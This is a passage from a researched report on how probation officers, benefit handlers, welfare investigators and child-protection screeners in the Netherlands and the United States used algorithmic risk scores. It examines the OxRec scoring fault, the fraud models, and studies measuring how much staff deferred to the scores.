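The figure of a quarter is not in the Inspectorate's report, so it is probably a generous rounding of 21 percent. The Inspectorate did not publish a combined figure, and the two official figures can't simply be added because one person can have both categories wrong. The share of combinations with at least one wrong category must lie between 21 and 27 percent, so a quarter is possible.

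More seriously, politicians and journalists treated these figures as shares of real cases. The simulation counted each combination of answers once, however many real people matched it. Suppose a tool has four possible combinations and gets one wrong. Its error rate in the simulation would be 25 percent, but the share of clients it got wrong could be 60 percent or 5 percent, depending on how many matched that combination.

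The same problem affects the finding that the score was usually too low. Three of the four possible answers about time in detention are for six months or longer, so most of the simulated people had apparently been locked up for at least that long, and the swap lowered their estimates. Real clients include suspects and people with sentences outside prison, and the swap raised their estimates. The simulation probably also contained far more people with a severe mental illness than officers see. The Inspectorate's figures show that the faults were large enough to matter, but they don't show how many clients were put in the wrong category or whether most of the errors were in the clients' favour.

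The Inspectorate also did not compare the faulty scores with who reoffended. "Wrong" here means that the scores differed from what the developers intended, and the developers' own formula had only limited accuracy in the Netherlands.

### What officers said about the score

Most of the evidence about the officers' views comes from those five interviews, which the Inspectorate paraphrases in one paragraph. Officers said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment in the final judgement, could be decisive in doubtful cases, and meant they had to think and explain less. Some also said they still had to justify their risk assessment in full and could depart from the score.

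These statements are compatible, since an officer may feel free to disagree with a score and still be relieved when it makes a hard case easier. But five people can't represent a service that writes tens of thousands of reports, and the Inspectorate doesn't say how it chose them. It also doesn't report whether officers feared blame for departing from the score. Because officers answered the 13 questions themselves, they could in principle have changed an answer to get a different result, as caseworkers in Wisconsin did with CANS, but the Inspectorate doesn't report whether any did.

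The service's records show that the officer's final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78 percent of cases in 2023 and 2024. The remaining 22 percent is close to the 21 percent of categories that were wrong, but this doesn't establish that officers corrected the errors. If OxRec gave the wrong category in 21 of 100 real cases and officers departed from it in 22, they could have caught all 21 errors or none. Finding out would require matching the departures to the errors case by case.

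The agreement rate does not show how much officers deferred to the tool either, because the officers and the formula considered much of the same history, as in Douglas County. In a 2021 study summarised by the Inspectorate, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam examined which factors best explained officers' final judgements. OxRec and the person's criminal history had the most influence, and OxRec was the strongest factor for violence. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the tool did not decide the outcome.

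The Inspectorate judged that officers received too little explanation of OxRec to know for whom it was less reliable. The screen did not show how much weight each factor carried, so an officer could not tell whether a high score came mainly from drug use or from age. Both points are the inspectors' assessment of the software and training, and they do not report what the five officers understood about the tool.

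Officers might not have disagreed with OxRec more often if they had understood it better. Those who use the service's tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences get about six months of special training and can see how many points each answer adds. Their judgement still matches the result in 82 percent of cases, slightly more often than with OxRec. They may agree because they have good reason to trust the tools, or because a mandatory score is persuasive even to someone who knows how it works.

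Those tools show officers only a category. On the most widely used one, "high" starts at a risk of about 20 percent, whereas on OxRec it starts at 30 percent for violence and 50 percent for any new offence. An officer who moves between the two could easily assume that "high" means the same on both.

### A mirror or a coin

The service says that officers use OxRec's result as a "mirror" to test their professional judgement, and that the tool neither decides the outcome nor replaces them. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) passes this account on to parliament. The Algorithm Register entry adds that research commissioned by the service found that officers work as intended. Both documents give management's view and contain no accounts from officers.

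The training material made stronger claims for the tool, although it did tell officers that OxRec only supported their judgement and that they could depart from the score. The Inspectorate quotes an internal podcast that told officers to use both OxRec and their own view, but then added, "Your own judgement is just as reliable as tossing a coin." Officers who believed this had little reason to trust their own view when it differed from the score. The Inspectorate cites no test of Dutch officers' unaided judgement to support the comparison.

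The podcast also suggested that an officer who thinks the risk is medium when OxRec rates it low could check whether the percentage was one or two points short of medium, and adjust their judgement accordingly. The Inspectorate reads this as encouragement to adopt the tool's result, although it could also mean that a score just below medium supports the officer's view. Either way, a gap of one or two points meant very little, because in the simulation, when the software underestimated the risk of any new offence, it was 4.9 points too low on average.

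A score is more useful as a check on a caseworker's judgement if the caseworker has already formed one. Teams in Douglas County had to reach a preliminary decision before they looked up the score. Dutch officers gathered all their information before they ran OxRec, but in the process the Inspectorate describes, they entered their final judgement only after seeing the result. The Inspectorate warns that the score could become an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far enough away from.

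The service found it hard to stop using OxRec, which is another reason to doubt that the tool was only a mirror. It told the Inspectorate that suspending OxRec would have very harmful operational consequences. Van Bruggen later told the Tweede Kamer that the change seemed small but affected many officers, and that new working arrangements took time. This may partly reflect the size of the service, since any change to a form that three organisations and the courts use will take a while. But the ministry also wants the tool back because it makes the work more efficient, and officers had said that it left them less to think about and explain. The tool may save time partly by reducing the reflection that a mirror is supposed to prompt.

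### Why nobody noticed

As with the technical fault in Allegheny County, people kept working with wrong scores for years. Dutch officers had little chance of discovering the swap because they saw one client's result at a time, without the weights, and a 34 percent chance of reoffending looks as plausible as 39 percent. They also often did not learn whether a client had reoffended. The service saw the algorithms as a way to make up for this by giving officers feedback based on similar people. Officers who took that feedback seriously may have learned to underestimate the risk for some clients and overestimate it for others.

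Officers could at least see that the form did not ask about severe mental illness. An officer who knew that this omission lowered the score could have explained in the report why a client with psychosis was at greater risk of reoffending than the OxRec score indicated. Some may have done so without training, but with it all officers could have learned how the omission affected the score.

The Inspectorate attributes the years of undetected errors to how the algorithms were managed. No single person or committee was responsible for them, knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations, and there were too few software tests to detect the mistakes. The service never repeated the Dutch validation after the launch. Arjen Schmidt of the Inspectorate told NOS, in the story Waarmaarraar reposted, that the service lacked the expertise to use such systems responsibly. He also thought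 staff trusted the tool too much.

Management did receive a warning about a different problem. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood question could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, and that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2 points on average. The Inspectorate found that the service had since taken no steps to prevent or measure discrimination. If the service had investigated Van Dijck's complaint seriously, someone might also have checked the code.

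### Whether officers would have advised differently

Nobody has established how often the faults changed an officer's advice. State Secretary Rutte, Van Bruggen's predecessor, wrote in the Ministry of Justice and Security's reply that this can't be determined afterwards, because the advice always rests on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct.

For an individual report, Rutte is probably right. An officer can't reliably say what they would have written in 2021 if the screen had shown 52 percent instead of 47. But the difficulty comes partly from how the service recorded decisions. If the software had stored each officer's own category before showing the score, the service could now count how often officers changed their category after seeing it.

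The Inspectorate notes that the probation service could have retrained the tool with data it had collected since 2018. The service could presumably still use that data to correct the swap and the drug weight, recalculate old scores, and count how often officers had adopted a category that the correct formula would not have given. It could also compare clients who scored 29 percent with those who scored 30. The two groups should be almost identical, but the software labelled the first low risk and the second medium. If officers' own ratings jumped at that point, the label was probably influencing them. This comparison would estimate the label's average effect, but it would not show in which cases the label changed the advice or whether a judge followed it.

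Another MP asked whether anyone was known to have demonstrably received a heavier punishment than they should have because of the algorithms. Van Bruggen answered no in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026). That answer offers little reassurance, since the government also says that nobody can trace the effect of the errors.

### Responsibility and the pause

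The Inspectorate addressed its recommendations to the board of the three organisations, not to the officers. Jessica Westerik of Reclassering Nederland responded on behalf of all three. She called the findings "confronting and valuable" and said the organisations took the resulting doubts about their tools very seriously, according to *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*, a report by the news agency ANP on Welingelichte Kringen. Both state secretaries expressed regret, and their published replies announce no measures against any individual.

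The blog GeenStijl, in *Algoritme reclassering schat sinds 2018 risico recidive te laag in*, mocked the probation service's "professionals" because apparently none of them had asked in seven years whether the low estimates were right. This is unfair to the officers, who could not see the formulas. But the service had insisted that the professional always makes the final choice, which makes it easier to blame the professional when the tool is wrong. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes this position well, although here the official criticism went to management.

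The ministry seems to have recognised the risk. In an internal note to the state secretary, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), officials wrote that one reason for responsible use was that officers should not have to answer for working with OxRec. The note does not report any worries from the officers themselves.

The Inspectorate told the organisations' board about its first findings in July 2025, and the service corrected the swap that autumn. The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times between the July warning and the pause. Since then, they have assessed the risk of reoffending without OxRec, with safeguards such as having a second officer review the advice. The service still uses the tools for sexual offences.

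The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has checked the software, investigated the neighbourhood and income questions, and made the other improvements. Van Bruggen told the Tweede Kamer that officers would be involved in this work. In August 2026, the tool was still "in development" and the service was repeating the Dutch validation, according to the Algorithm Register. The government had promised parliament an update in the autumn. As of early October, there was no known announcement that officers were using OxRec again.

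## Benefit-fraud detection in the Netherlands and Michigan

Dutch probation officers ran OxRec on everyone they advised the courts about. Fraud-detection models are used earlier, to select which people an official will examine. The official still judges each flagged file but doesn't see the rest, and may never learn why the model flagged it.

Very few frontline officials give their own accounts in the published work on these systems. Most accounts come from senior officials, auditors and journalists, and the most detailed descriptions of investigators at work come from people they investigated.

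### What reached the Dutch handlers

The Netherlands helps parents pay for childcare through a benefits department that used to be part of the tax administration. After a criminal gang defrauded the benefits system, politicians pressed the department to catch more fraud. It then reclaimed large sums from tens of thousands of parents, often over small administrative errors, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

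From April 2013 to November 2019, the department used a risk model every month to select applications for childcare and housing benefits for staff to check by hand. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model. Developers trained it on correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application or change to an existing one with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and produced a score between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring applications went to officials known as handlers.

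Handlers could not see which indicators had produced a score. The tax administration told the authority in writing that handlers did not know why the system had selected a case. This account comes from management, and no handler is quoted on what it was like to work this way.

Until October 2018, the indicators included whether the applicant was a Dutch national, which the authority judged discriminatory. Handlers could look up an applicant's nationality, because the right to benefits depends partly on lawful residence, but they could not see that being foreign had contributed to the file being sent to them.

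They also could not tell how risky a selected application had been rated. An employee told the authority that handlers received the 100 highest-scoring applications, while the department described a threshold of 0.8, with lower-scoring applications added to make up the numbers. The department selected nearly 93,000 applications over 80 months, or about 1,160 a month, so 100 can't have been the usual monthly total. If it did add lower-scoring applications, whether an application was selected depended partly on how many the staff could handle.

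The model predicted errors, which are much more common than fraud, but the parliamentary inquiry of 2024 found that in practice people confused the two. A handler who knew only that the system had singled out a parent might therefore treat a missing receipt as evidence of fraud instead of phoning to clear up a mistake.

### Hearings about the handlers

In autumn 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned witnesses under oath in 19 public hearings. Giest and Klievink (2022), in *More than a digital system*, analysed the transcripts, finding relevant passages in 13, and interviewed two government experts. They name the witnesses but give the post of only one, the former director-general Uijlenbroek, so their article can't be read as a record of what handlers said.

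Uijlenbroek said that people had been "pressed into the straitjacket of those systems and structures" and could no longer properly assess the substance of a case. This is believable, but Uijlenbroek, as a former head of the organisation, has some reason to blame its systems. Another witness, Van Tuyll, said that a fraud team that could not find the organisers of fraud turned to the parents and suspected them from the outset. "Then you will search very deeply," Van Tuyll said, in the researchers' machine translation.

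Giest and Klievink conclude that staff formally had discretion but felt they had hardly any. A handler might have thought that a parent had made an honest mistake, but this impression counted for little against the system's result, and staff lacked a good way to report such concerns. Managers assumed that the fraud team and the benefits team kept to their separate tasks, so they did not notice how much the fraud team was influencing the benefits team and did not give handlers instructions or training for their changed job.

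This testimony is hard to use as an explanation of the risk model. Giest and Klievink link the model to the fraud team, CAF, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes them separately. In its account, the model selected individual applications, while CAF pursued organised fraud, often through childcare providers. A parent could therefore come under suspicion because of their provider, regardless of their risk score. Van Tuyll's description fits CAF at least as well as the handlers who received the model's selections.

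Most victims of the scandal probably did not come under suspicion through the model. Of the people the model selected, the government's recovery organisation has recognised about 5,500 as victims, while journalists put the total number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000.

Giest and Klievink's most direct evidence from ordinary staff is a February 2021 newspaper article that quoted employees' messages from the agency's internal network. In the messages, employees described heavy workloads, poor computer systems and pressure to deliver results. The newspaper chose which messages to print, and the researchers then summarised them.

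### What the files record

The benefits department later examined how its handlers had treated the people the model selected. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), handlers who had not worked on the cases went through 1,200 of these people's files and 1,200 files from other checks. They recorded what their colleagues had done, without judging whether it was right. Two outside professors reviewed the design and results.

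For childcare benefits, the comparison group consisted of people who received large amounts, whom the department already considered risky:

| What the handler did | Selected by the model | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for evidence | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Sent a reminder after an incomplete reply or none | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Phoned the applicant or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
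| Marked the applicant for future manual checks | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Added that mark after stopping the benefit | 91 of 100 | 51 of 100 |

The department concluded that there was no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model. That fits most of these figures, but the study only compared people the model had flagged with people the department had flagged in other ways, so both groups could have been treated badly. The researchers also drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group, so the study can't show whether handlers cut benefits more often when the model had selected the case. The comparison group for housing benefits was unsuitable.

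By law, the department had to send a reminder and wait for the deadline to pass before it stopped a benefit. Most files with an incomplete reply contained no reminder. Some work processes used a letter that reminded the applicant and stopped the benefit at the same time, so handlers who sent it were following an office procedure that broke the law.

Handlers had more freedom over the mark for future checks, called *afwijkend behandelen* ("handle differently"), which sent all of a person's later applications and changes to a handler. The instructions did not make clear when to use it. After stopping a childcare benefit, handlers added the mark much more often if the model had selected the case. They may have taken the selection as a reason for lasting suspicion, or they may have marked people for not fully answering a request for evidence, which was true of 88 of the 100 people in the model-selected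 group and 53 of the 100 in the other group. The study relied on files, and interviews could have helped to separate these explanations.

### Michigan takes staff out of the decision

Michigan's unemployment agency automated fraud detection much more fully than the Dutch department did. It bought the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) for $47 million to save money and catch fraud in unemployment claims. The system could issue a fraud finding against a person without an official looking at the case.

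Some claimants received an online questionnaire with pre-loaded answers, some of which triggered a finding of fraud by default. Failing to respond within ten days also triggered one. The state could then seize tax refunds and garnish wages. The system made roughly 48,000 accusations, about five times as many as its predecessor. When claimants found lawyers, the state often could not produce evidence for the accusation.

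A 2016 audit found fraud in only 8 percent of the appeals, while 64 percent ended in a reversal or dismissal. These percentages don't apply to all the accusations, because people who had done nothing wrong were probably more likely to appeal, but they show that the system made serious mistakes that a person checking the evidence might have caught.

The agency laid off 432 employees, about a third of its staff, when it introduced MiDAS. Giest and Klievink say the cuts fell mostly on frontline positions, but their figures don't clearly support this. The number of employees working directly with customers fell from about 260 to 184, which accounts for only about 76 of the 432 jobs. Some of the other employees who were laid off may have examined claims without meeting claimants. During the audit, the agency failed to answer 89 percent of calls, so a claimant who wanted to explain an honest mistake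 could rarely reach anyone.

Giest and Klievink reconstruct this case from audits, legislation, a lawsuit and other published reports. They have no interviews with Michigan staff, so the study doesn't show whether employees noticed the false accusations, objected to them or felt responsible. They report that the agency later hired staff to monitor how employees used the system, and contractors to answer calls, establish facts and settle simple disputes.

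The change was more visible in Michigan than in the Netherlands. Michigan's agency had openly given the decision to software, so critics could demand that it return the decision to people, and the state legislature eventually required this. Dutch handlers had kept the formal decision throughout, so managers saw the model as a small improvement to an existing process. Michigan's remedy therefore resembles the arrangement the Dutch already had. Having an official make the decision helps only if the official knows enough about the case to disagree with the software and has the time and permission to do so.

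### The people on Rotterdam's list

Rotterdam used a welfare-fraud model from 2017 until pausing it in 2021. The investigators who dealt with flagged people did a different job from the city's work coaches. Annemarie de Rotte, director of the city's income department, said that human consultants always assessed the people the model flagged and made the final decision on whether to remove their benefits. She was responding to *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (Pulitzer Center, 2023), an investigation by WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

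Her answer shows that the model did not cut anyone's benefits by itself, but not what the consultants knew when they started. According to Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and its documentation, officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by score and referred about 1,000 a year for investigation. It is unclear whether investigators saw the scores or the reasons for them.

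Some referrals led to a check of bank statements or proof of address. Others led to a home visit, where investigators reportedly looked through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Pepita Ceelie, whom the algorithm selected in 2021, said she had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The investigation took more than five months and found no wrongdoing. Jacqueline Nieuwstraten, a lawyer who had handled dozens of appeals, said investigators failed to consider individual circumstances properly. De Rotte said the city tried to treat people with respect. The article doesn't quote an investigator.

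Investigators could be just as intrusive without the model. The city also chose people by theme, such as single men in a certain neighbourhood, which is how it selected a man the journalists call Oran. Investigators accused him of fraud over a loan from a relative, although he had documented the loan as the city asked. He cleared his name after two appeals, and the city refunded €6,000. His case suggests that the strict rules and the way staff applied them were a large part of the problem, and that a better model would not have changed either.

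Frontline staff also influenced whom the model selected. Its 315 inputs included caseworkers' opinions of clients' appearance and how outgoing they were. A caseworker who recorded such an impression while helping someone look for work might not have known that it could later count towards a fraud score. The Danish job consultants who kept their labels out of the files had worried about this kind of reuse.

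The Rotterdam Court of Audit found too little coordination between the developers of the city's algorithms and the employees who used them. It also criticised the city for not checking whether the algorithms were better than the human methods they replaced.

### What a preselected pile hides

An investigator could not have made that check from their own cases. Suppose a city has 10,000 welfare recipients, including 2,000 single mothers, and one in five people in every group has an error in their file. A model selects 1,000 people for investigation, half of them single mothers, but is no better than chance at finding errors.

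A single mother has a 25 percent chance of being investigated, while anyone else has a chance of about 6 percent. Investigators can't work this out unless somebody tells them how many single mothers receive welfare in the city. They will find about 100 errors among the 500 single mothers they investigate and 100 among the 500 others, and these identical rates make the selection look fair.

Single mothers make up a fifth of recipients and are responsible for a fifth of the errors, but they account for half the errors investigators find. Investigators who remember the cases but not these proportions may even conclude that the model is right to target single mothers.

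Investigators have the same problem judging whether the model works at all. Dutch benefit handlers reduced or stopped 60 to 70 percent of the claims the model selected. This would be strong evidence of a good model only if the rate was much lower among the files the model had passed over, though a handler might have taken the figure alone as proof. The department also applied the rules very strictly at the time, so the figure partly reflects what counted as an error.

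According to internal documents, Rotterdam's model was only 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If investigators found errors in 20 of every 100 randomly chosen files, they would find them in about 30 of every 100 files the model selected. An investigator who handled only selected files could not tell whether 30 was a good result.

Staff need to see some randomly chosen files, or at least their results, because more experience with selected cases doesn't solve this problem. After Rotterdam paused its model, it began choosing people at random, De Rotte said in 2023. Random checks can also be intrusive, but the city can use them to estimate how common errors are among ordinary recipients.

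### Amsterdam compares the model with its caseworkers

Amsterdam tested its model, Smart Check, against caseworkers before relying on it. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker normally decided whether the application looked suspicious enough to send to an investigator. The city hoped the model could do this with fewer unnecessary investigations. More than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser.

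In the pilot from April to July 2023, Smart Check labelled applications as worth investigating or not. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's machine-translated entry in the Algorithm Register, the tool also showed which data had led to the label. An enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation. If so, a second employee investigated it and a third, from the income department, made the final decision. Income staff could also refer applications that Smart Check had not flagged.

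The city wrote instructions and provided training to stop employees from trusting the label too much. As described, this was a much better arrangement than the Dutch benefit handlers had. But the entry describes the city's plan, so it doesn't show whether employees read the explanations or felt free to reject a label.

Reporters obtained versions of the model and results from the pilot for *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Before the pilot, the city had compared the model's mistakes with its caseworkers'. The first version was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality, while caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. After the developers adjusted the training data, the model treated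 Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally in tests and seemed more accurate than the caseworkers.

These advantages disappeared in the pilot, when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check and also had a person review each one. The model flagged more applications than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones that needed a closer look. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had been. The city still claims in its register that the model can select applications better than an employee, but the pilot did not support this.

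This comparison was possible because a caseworker and the model judged the same applications. But the city found errors mainly by investigating, so it would usually miss those in applications that both the caseworker and the model had passed over. The model was also trained on 3,400 earlier investigations, so it had little data on the kinds of applicants officials had rarely investigated.

The reporters' article contains no account from a caseworker who took part in the pilot. Fraud investigators had helped to develop Smart Check, but on the city's side the article quotes only Bodaar, the pilot's manager Paul de Koning and the data scientist Loek Berkers. Bodaar, who had been a social worker and then a fraud investigator, comes closest to a frontline view. He said the city had wanted to check only people who really needed checking, and that needless investigations could mean it had "wrongly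 harassed people". By 2025 he was firmly against using AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

De Koning had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project in November 2023. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. Berkers found this hard to accept, because the city's analysis had shown that the caseworkers' choices were biased too. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

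## Caseworkers' accounts checked against recorded decisions

Amsterdam deliberately compared its caseworkers with a model. A software fault made a similar comparison possible in Allegheny County, where it sometimes showed call screeners the wrong risk score between August 2016 and February 2019. Researchers later calculated the correct scores and checked whether screeners had gone along with the wrong ones.

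Researchers can test some of what caseworkers say in interviews against records of algorithmic scores and the decisions that followed. Many caseworkers say that they notice when a score is wrong, that their judgement makes decisions fairer, and that the score seldom changes their minds. Most of the evidence comes from American child-protection agencies, which record both scores and decisions.

### Decisions made with the wrong score

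The Allegheny tool looked up a family's records each time a screener ran it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* explains that some of these searches wrongly returned zero, so the tool might score a child with several past referrals as if there had been none. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still open the databases and read the correct records.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores with the right inputs. Most of the scores on the screen had been correct or nearly correct, and the wrong ones were usually too low. Some differences arose because records change as a case develops, for example when someone else turns out to be the alleged perpetrator, rather than because of a fault.

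Staff decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Among referrals that should have had a mandatory flag, staff screened in about the same share regardless of the displayed score, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

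Screeners could have produced this pattern without noticing that any score was wrong. Suppose two families both score 12. One has little history, and the other has five earlier referrals that the tool counted as none. A screener who read only the records would probably investigate families like the second more often. The study is good evidence that screeners did not depend on the score, but weaker evidence that they can tell a wrong score from a correct one.

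Which of these happened made little difference to the children, but it matters for other kinds of fault. In the Dutch probation tool, formulas were swapped, so the score could be wrong even when every answer on the form was correct, and reading the records would not have revealed the error.

Staff were much worse at correcting scores that were too high. They screened in 66 percent of all referrals with a mandatory flag, and 57 percent of those the tool had flagged by mistake. Some of the mistakenly flagged referrals presumably deserved an investigation because of the new allegation, so 57 percent is not an error rate. But the researchers' longer follow-up, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reports a slight tendency to follow the tool when screening out required a supervisor's approval. This fits the pressure not to override that screeners described to Kawakami and colleagues.

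In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared staff decisions when the displayed score was wrong with decisions when it was correct, using 14,475 referrals and taking into account the displayed score, the allegations and other details. When the score was too low, staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in the referral than when the same score was correct. When it was too high, they were only about 4 points less likely to do so.

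Cheng and Chouldechova suggest, as Eiermann and colleagues did for Douglas County, that staff may be more worried about missing a child in danger. The fault may also have contributed. It mostly erased information, so a score could be too high when the missing fact counted in the family's favour. A long list of past referrals is probably more likely to catch a screener's attention than such a fact.

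### Screeners who had worked without a score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises the possibility that screeners coped well because many had learned the job before the tool existed. If so, that protection would disappear as experienced screeners leave.

Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into 11 seniors who had worked at the hotline before the tool, 16 juniors who had started afterwards, and 49 mostly temporary workers. On referrals without a mandatory flag, a score that was too low raised the chance of a screen-in by about 14 percentage points for seniors, 15 for juniors and 14 for the temporary workers. But juniors may have responded much like seniors because they had learned from the seniors around them to check the records, so the result does not show what would happen in an office where nobody remembered working without a score.

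Seniors did, however, screen in more referrals than juniors at every score, and their decisions followed the score slightly less closely. A senior was about 15 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral with a score of 20 than an otherwise similar one with a score of 1. For a junior, the difference was about 21 points.

Part of that difference may come from the family's history, which the score summarises but the researchers could not fully account for. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to more experienced screeners. The study measured decisions, not what happened to the children afterwards, so it can't show whether senior screeners were too quick to investigate or junior ones too slow.

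### What a smaller racial gap shows

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a post by the University of Minnesota research lab GroupLens, summarises research by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues on the same hotline. If the tool had made every decision between August 2016 and May 2018, the county would have investigated 68 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children. Staff who used the tool investigated 50 percent of Black children and 43 percent of white children.

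The gap was therefore 18 percentage points for the tool alone and 7 for the staff. These are revised figures from an extended analysis. The original 2022 paper gave gaps of 20 and 9 points, so the comparison hardly changed.

The researchers visited the hotline and asked staff how they had reduced the gap. Most thought the tool scored people with many public records too high, and Black families more often have such records. A few said they consciously tried to reduce racial disparities. Most described the reduction as a side effect of looking at each family's circumstances.

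One worker said a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance. The model had stopped using welfare records by then, but it did use them in the period the figures cover.

The workers' explanation is plausible, but the researchers had first shown them a chart and told them that their decisions had reduced the disparities. People asked to explain a success tend to find a reason that reflects well on them. The figures also depend on an assumed rule for which scores would have led to an investigation, because the tool came with no instructions for most scores. Following that rule would have meant investigating more children of both races than the staff did.

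A smaller gap is also weak evidence of better decisions. If the county had chosen which children to investigate by tossing a coin, it would have investigated about half of the Black children and half of the white children. That would have closed the gap but missed about half of the children in danger. To judge whether staff improved on the tool's accuracy, researchers would need to know which children were in danger, including those nobody visited.

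It is also doubtful that the tool itself made the staff's decisions more equal. GroupLens reports that the gap was 9 points before the county introduced the tool, and that the county credited the tool with reducing it to 7. But the longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that introducing the tool had no significant effect on disparities. It still supports the finding that staff with the tool produced much smaller disparities than the tool would have alone.

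Cheng and Chouldechova found that in the months after the county fixed the fault, staff were 5.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral about Black children than one about white children with the same score. Once the researchers adjusted for the allegations and other details, the difference fell to 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

This suggests that race had little direct influence on the screeners. But a teacher might describe the same situation as more serious in a Black family than in a white one, and adjusting for the allegation would hide that.

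### Whether seeing the score changes decisions

Most of the screeners Kawakami and colleagues met thought the score had little influence, and in the Douglas County transcripts, teams changed only two decisions after seeing a score. Allegheny's records suggest that the tool had a larger effect, at least at first. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that before the tool existed, staff screened in 58 percent of the referrals that would have qualified for a mandatory flag, and afterwards they screened in 71 percent.

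Staff still screened in about 45 percent of all referrals, so they must have screened in fewer of the others. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the increase came suddenly in the month of the launch, and the researchers knew of no change in policy or in the type of calls. A screener might not notice such a shift, especially if they had never worked without the tool.

Three other studies compared meetings where a team could see a score with meetings where it could not. The tool in each study predicted removal from home within two years, and the team made the decision.

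| Place | Who could see the score | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County, Colorado | Teams selected at random, day by day | A year-long trial from February 2019 | Slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates |
| A large Colorado county | Teams discussing randomly selected households | 4,681 children, November 2020 to March 2022 | No more investigations, but fewer hospital visits linked to harm |
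| A large western county | Teams meeting in the morning | 6,845 observations in the main regressions | Fewer investigations of some lower-risk referrals, with effects that faded |

The Douglas County trial is the least informative about children. Grimon and Mills, who ran the trial in the larger Colorado county, explain that Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomised teams each day instead of randomising families. If someone reported a family again, a team with the score might discuss it after a team without the score had discussed the first report. This blurred the comparison between families over time. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, which lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children's later outcomes.

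The western county launched its tool in December 2021. Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss up to four referrals. The software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, and Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this apparent natural experiment to estimate the tool's effect in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*.

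The comparison would be almost as good as a randomised trial if mornings and afternoons were otherwise alike. The average risk score was 11 in both, but the reports differed somewhat in who had made them and what they alleged. Morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent. The county had no reliable record of meeting times from before the launch, so the researchers couldn't check whether mornings had always been different. They describe a before-and-after comparison of the two groups in their methods section, but write in their limitations section that the unreliable times made this impossible.

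The results are therefore uncertain. In the model with the most controls, the screen-in rate was about 9 percentage points lower among staff who used the tool, for both low-risk and medium-risk referrals. Changes in the other categories were smaller and unclear. But in the simple averages, teams screened in a higher share of referrals with the tool (46 percent) than without it (39 percent). Vaithianathan also led the development of similar tools, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

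Haim and Vaithianathan also found that the colour shown with a score might affect decisions. The screen divided scores into categories from green to red. Staff screened in more referrals just above the line between orange and red than just below it, although the estimated risks were almost the same. Most of the other boundaries had no detectable effect, and the screening rate unexpectedly fell just above the lowest one, so this is only weak evidence that the display influenced the teams.

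The tool affected decisions less over time, even though teams consulted it more often. The researchers suggest that staff had either absorbed what they learned from the scores or come to disregard them. The decisions alone don't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters a lot for whether the county should keep paying for the tool.

### A tool that helped although workers did not simply follow it

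Grimon and Mills provide the best evidence that a score can matter without workers simply following it. The software randomly assigned whether a score was available for each household, and generally kept that assignment if someone reported the family again. The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records, which the tool had not used.

Teams with access to scores investigated about 30 percent of children, no more than teams without access, and did not increase investigations of high-scoring children. But children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This suggests that the teams did use the tool, even though their investigation rates did not show it.

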